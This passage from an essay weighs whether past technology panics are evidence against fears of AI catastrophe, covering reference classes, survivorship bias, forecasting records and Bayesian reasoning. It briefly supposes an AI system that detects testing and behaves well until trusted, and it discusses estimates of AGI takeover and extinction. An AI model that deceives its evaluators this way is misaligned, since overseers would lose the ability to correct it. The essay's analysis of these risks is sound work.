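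Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, gave a more careful reply than Andreessen's in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They argue that the use of AI in the economy advances more slowly than AI methods do, because organisations have to change how they work, and that it advances most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Organisations would not give important jobs to a system that misbehaved in minor ones, so people would discover many faults before much depended on it. They also distinguish capability from power, since people decide what a system has access to. They take accidents and misuse seriously but consider a takeover by superhuman AI speculative.

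This reply is consistent with everything in Anthropic's report, and the report partly supports it, because staff found the faults while little was at stake. But Claude could reach real websites while the company was still testing it, so developers sometimes give a system access before testing has shown it to be reliable. The reply would also fail if a system could detect that it was being tested and behave well until people trusted it. Much of the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is therefore about whether ordinary testing would catch such a system in time.

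### Who gives the warning

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

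Orben notes that media panics usually concern a technology's effect on other people, such as children, women or immigrants, and that the critics seem "interestingly immune" to it themselves. Mary Preston, for example, was a paediatrician who worried about the effect of radio dramas on children, and she did not write the dramas herself. By contrast, AI researchers who warn of extinction are helping to build the technology and expect that they would die too. If familiarity calmed people about AI, as it seems to calm them about media, AI's builders should be the least worried. Many of them are unworried, but 1,100 signatures are hard to explain as fear of the unfamiliar.

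Still, the letter is only modest evidence that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone could sign it as a precaution while thinking a disaster unlikely. People who believe that AI will be enormously powerful are also more likely to work on it, so AI companies may attract worried people as well as enthusiastic ones.

Financial interests can also influence experts' warnings. Thomas Edison knew as much about electricity as almost anyone when he campaigned against alternating current in the 1880s, but his rival George Westinghouse was selling it. AI company employees who ask for a slower pace are warning about their own product, which is less obviously self-serving. Their warnings could still benefit their employers by making the product sound powerful or by leading to rules that hurt smaller competitors more. These possible motives are a reason to examine the evidence behind a warning and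 not just count the people who signed it.

### Earlier predictions of the end

Someone who gives up bicycles and jazz can still make a version of the argument. Landau-Taylor compares the fear of AI with earlier predictions, many of them from scientists or statesmen, that technology would destroy civilization:

- Between the world wars, politicians such as Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, expected bombing to do it.
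- In 1950 Leo Szilard, who had been right about the chain reaction, drew attention to cobalt bombs, which might spread lethal fallout for years.
- Ehrlich predicted mass famine, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned of exhausted resources and worsening pollution.
- In the 1980s scientists warned that soot from burning cities could block the sun and cause a "nuclear winter".

In Landau-Taylor's account, people who wrongly predicted the end of civilization started with a sound argument that something could destroy it in principle, then concluded without good reason that this would happen soon. Activists and journalists dropped the experts' caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public lost interest. He thinks people make the same leap when they predict the effects of AI. His example is a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who assumed a particular path to transformative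 AI because it was simpler to analyse, though she called it "relatively unrealistic".

This comparison is much harder to dismiss than the one with trains. The feared harm was of a similar size, and some of those who warned of it were experts. Landau-Taylor also offers a reason why the earlier alarms failed that might apply to AI, which the second step requires.

But his cases did not all fail in the same way. Ehrlich gave dates for the famines he predicted, and those dates passed without them. The fear of bombing also had a fair test. In 1937 British planners expected 600,000 deaths in the first 60 days of an air war, but German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians during the entire Second World War.

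Nuclear winter is a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war, so it has never been tested directly. Landau-Taylor points out that smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and that Canadian wildfire smoke reached the stratosphere in 2017 but cleared faster than the models implied. This is some evidence against the models, but weaker than a failed prediction of nuclear winter itself would be. Fears about the cobalt bomb are also untested, because nobody built one. Warnings about pollution seem to have been at least partly heeded, since Landau-Taylor himself says that rich countries made industry clean up.

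Landau-Taylor's complaint about the jump from "possible" to "soon" is a good one, and it applies more to some parts of the case about AI than to others. METR's measurements give people better grounds than they had in 2020 for expecting very capable systems soon, but no comparable measurement shows that such systems will soon escape control. Landau-Taylor does not claim that his pattern settles the matter, and says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

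Grey goo is an even closer parallel. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology, warned that tiny self-copying machines might consume all life on Earth if they got loose. The machines themselves would do the harm, the result would be extinction, and the warning came from a pioneer of the field. In the early 2000s, some campaigners expected a nanotechnology arms race within about a decade and wanted a single international body to control the technology. The engineering turned out to be far too difficult. In 2004, Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-copying machines that could spread out of control.

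A warning can therefore have all three features that are supposed to set AI apart and still not have come true so far. The obvious difference is that AI systems that choose their own actions already exist, while nobody has built a machine like Drexler's. But these are not the systems that people expect to cause extinction, and a sceptic can fairly say that getting from today's systems to those might also prove much harder than it looks.

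### Failed predictions and survivors

Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so a list of failed ones is weaker evidence that new warnings are wrong. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each of which develops ten technologies that people say will kill everyone. If each technology has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, about 349 planets survive all ten. If the chance is one in a thousand, about 990 survive. In either case, historians on every surviving planet will record ten warnings of extinction and no extinctions, even though each technology was a hundred times as likely to kill everyone in the first case.

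Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have lived to observe anything else, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. If Leslie is right, survival does count as evidence that the dangers were small. In the numerical example, it would favour the safer technologies by 990 to 349, or nearly three to one, but that is far from conclusive.

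Lesser disasters, such as a famine or the collapse of European civilization, don't raise this puzzle, because people would survive to observe them. Most of Landau-Taylor's examples were predictions of such disasters, so the ones that failed a fair test count against the people who made them. Some people who fear extinction from AI also expect serious but survivable accidents first. If AI systems become far more capable without causing any, people will be able to see that this prediction failed, and it will similarly count against those who made it.

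## When a track record should outweigh an argument

In a 2024 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he could not see why intelligent people were convinced by the comparison between fear of AI and fear of coffee. One fear that proved unfounded shows only that fears are sometimes unfounded, which everybody already knew. He likened the comparison to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

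Alexander's more charitable reading was that people may mention coffee to remind listeners of other panics, such as the one over violent video games, and so of a rule of thumb that alarms are usually false. But a listener could just as easily think of tobacco, leaded petrol or the opioid OxyContin, which people worried about too little. Anyone relying on the rule would first need to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thought nobody had done this and that it might be impossible. Mazur's count of health scares is a start, but he found more true warnings than false ones, which does not support the rule.

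Alexander also admitted that he had once liked an argument of the same form from the other side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, points out that Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had taken this as a caution against being sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But this is a single case, and the experts who called perpetual motion impossible were right. The coffee and Rutherford examples are good answers only to people who claim to be certain, and few do.

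### Why the outside view works for planning

A much better case for relying on track records comes from psychology. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on decision-making. As he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long the book would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this but had not thought of it when making his own estimate. The team finished the book eight years later. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's comparison a fluke, but argues that a well-chosen class of similar cases will at least give a roughly correct estimate.

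Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster finds the average outcome in a reference class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and then moves that estimate back toward the average:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what then happened. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, similar novels sell 4,000 on average, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If editors' impressions had never predicted sales, *r* would be zero and the best guess would be 4,000, whatever the editor expected. The formula is for quantities such as sales, but it suggests that the worse a kind of argument has predicted in the past, the more the track record should outweigh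 it.

Planning suits this method because there are many similar projects with known outcomes, and planners nearly always err toward optimism. Feedback also matters. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure contain the right answer, the ranges typically miss it more than a quarter of the time. But weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature are about as reliable as they should be, probably because forecasters make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether it was right.

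Warnings of an AI catastrophe do not meet these conditions well. Few past cases are similar, most of those have no clear outcome, and nobody can calculate *r* for arguments about superhuman AI. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. People may worry too much about new things, but they may also ignore dangers that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. Alexander points out that deciding which bias to correct for is as hard as the original question. Kahneman and Tversky themselves called some forecasting problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, "essentially unique" and said that experts would have to rely on the details of the case.

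Defenders of the comparison with past panics can find a reply in the same report. The percentages by which two novel products went over budget can be compared, even if their development costs seem impossible to compare. Similarly, warnings about AI may be comparable with warnings about DDT even if AI is unlike DDT. There is also reason to distrust anyone who says that this time is different. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, wrote that decision makers strongly tend to treat problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. People would therefore probably call AI a special case whether or not it was one.

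### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for taking an outside view of AI, and his forecasts depend heavily on which history he starts from. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he described the past as a series of abrupt jumps to faster economic growth and suggested that another might be near. By his figures, farming populations doubled about every 860 years, and the modern economy doubles about every 15. He extrapolated that the economy would double every week or two in the next era.

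In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compared the AI boom of the time with several earlier ones that impressive demonstrations had set off. He thought it looked no different, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He also expected problems to become apparent before it was too late, because most innovation comes in many small steps. The boom has since gone far beyond the earlier ones, so his comparison is much less convincing now.

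By 2010 the phrase "outside view" had become common in online arguments about AI, and Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, complained that people were using it to end discussion. One blogger had dismissed the idea that AI would transform the world by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly failed every time. Hanson classed the same idea with the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would pick the origin of life. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can respond to the other's class with one that gives a different answer.

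Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view, which predicts from how similar cases turned out, works for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. A student's past essays are a good guide to the next one because they are so alike. Yudkowsky thought these experiments gave no reason to stop listening to arguments when the cases differ as much as self-improving AI and the spread of farming. For such cases, he preferred to reason from causes and make only weak, vague predictions.

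Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments and could hardly be accused of halting them. He thought they should ask how well grounded each side's concepts were, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", and what track record other people had in using them. That seems fair. A causal argument that depends on untested concepts can go wrong at every step, and vague predictions are hard to score.

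Yudkowsky's test for a good reference class is that the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. AI might pass this test for a list of past panics that includes coffee, jazz and mass famine, because those have so little in common. But such a varied class would be of little use. Kahneman and Tversky warned that a very broad class may be too mixed for meaningful comparison.

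In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people drop the term "outside view" and name the specific method they meant. He had heard the term used for reference classes, for extending a trend, for deferring to experts, and for the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet all of them benefited from the good reputation that reference classes had earned in experiments. Under his proposal, someone who says that "the outside view" is against an AI catastrophe would have to cite a set of past cases or acknowledge that they are relying on a hunch.

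Other writers keep the term but speak of "an" outside view, and recommend combining several reference classes, weighted by how relevant each seems. Election forecasters combine models in this way and can check their weights against past elections. For AI, the weights are largely a matter of judgement, which leaves much of the original disagreement unresolved.

### From one in 10,000 to one in six

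The most thorough attempt to do this for AI catastrophe is by the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. These are his main results on extinction over fifty years, with two classes that measure something only loosely related to it:

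| Reference class | What he measured | Lowest | Weighted average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
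| Known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.005% | 0.06% |

The average for a more capable species is over a thousand times the average for known threats. Different ways of combining the classes give estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control.

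Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical assumption that amounts to starting with half an extinction and half a survival already on the record. This keeps the estimated risk above zero, whereas a simple count would give zero because no invention has ever wiped out humanity. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 / (*n* + 1). That is about 4.5% with 10 inventions and about 0.6% with 80, so the estimate depends heavily on how many inventions the forecaster counts as threatening.

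Freitas-Groff calls the exercise a rough starting point. He thinks the objection about tennis is informative but not damning, because some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of figures shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low one. For example, people who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should worry more about AI. Most of his classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%. This fits the sceptics' view that a catastrophe will probably not happen, but a chance of 1 in 6, or even 1 in 100, would still be too high to ignore.

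Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that AI existential risk has no adequate reference class. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers because most car accidents happen in much the same ways. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Among superforecasters, people with excellent records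 of predicting world events, the median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at people who cite high estimates of the risk to justify restricting AI, but it applies equally to the argument from past panics. If no past case resembles AI closely enough to show that the danger is large, past panics can't show that it is small. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could then be confident that restricting AI development was likely to make the risk worse.

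They also discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but deliberately set aside why forecasters might underestimate it. They defend this choice by arguing that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle for lawmakers, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is.

### The records of forecasters

Another approach is to trust AI forecasts from people who have forecast well before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this can work for very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first reports it exactly, while the second never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A good record on elections therefore cannot show whether a forecaster who puts some disaster at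 1% should have said one in a million.

To the extent that the estimates are worth anything, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, because past research found that specialists forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on various benchmarks more than AI experts did. The median superforecaster, for example, expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

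These results concern the pace of progress, not danger. Someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep control of it. The forecasts also covered a single surge in a single field, so they are closer to one test of the forecasters than to many independent tests. The results do weaken any low estimate of risk that depended on slow progress.

### How much the starting point matters

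A short calculation shows how a track record and an argument combine. Its figures are illustrative and are not an estimate of the risk from AI. The rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if a warning is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of ten. One analyst starts from a reference class in which 5% of warnings proved right, or odds of 1 to 19. The evidence raises those odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. Another analyst starts from Mazur's 18 true warnings and 13 false ones. The same evidence raises those odds to 180 to 13, or about 93%.

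The analysts agree completely about the evidence, but one thinks the warning is probably false and the other is nearly sure it is true. Switching from the 5% class to Mazur's multiplies the odds that the warning is true by about 26, which is more than the evidence does. Neither class is obviously right for AI, because the warnings in Mazur's class were all about health, and a class with a 5% success rate might consist mostly of complaints about novels and jazz.

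Evidence can also lose its force if most warnings in the class had it too. For instance, if eminent scientists supported nearly all the earlier warnings, including the false ones, their support for a new warning has a likelihood ratio close to one, because the base rate already reflects it. Someone who says that AI is different from earlier false alarms therefore needs to point to evidence that those alarms lacked.

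A track record is most useful for setting how much evidence to demand. If a warning starts with a 5% chance of being right, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach even odds. If it starts at 1 in 1,000, it needs a ratio of 999. A sceptic who thinks that warnings like those about AI have almost always failed can therefore reasonably demand very strong evidence. People may still want to take precautions well before the odds are even, as a tenant might leave a building over a 5% chance of fire. An analyst who uses only the base rate is assuming that the likelihood ratio is one. The only way to find the actual ratio is to examine the argument, including its mechanism, the tests it has passed, and what people would expect to see if it were wrong.
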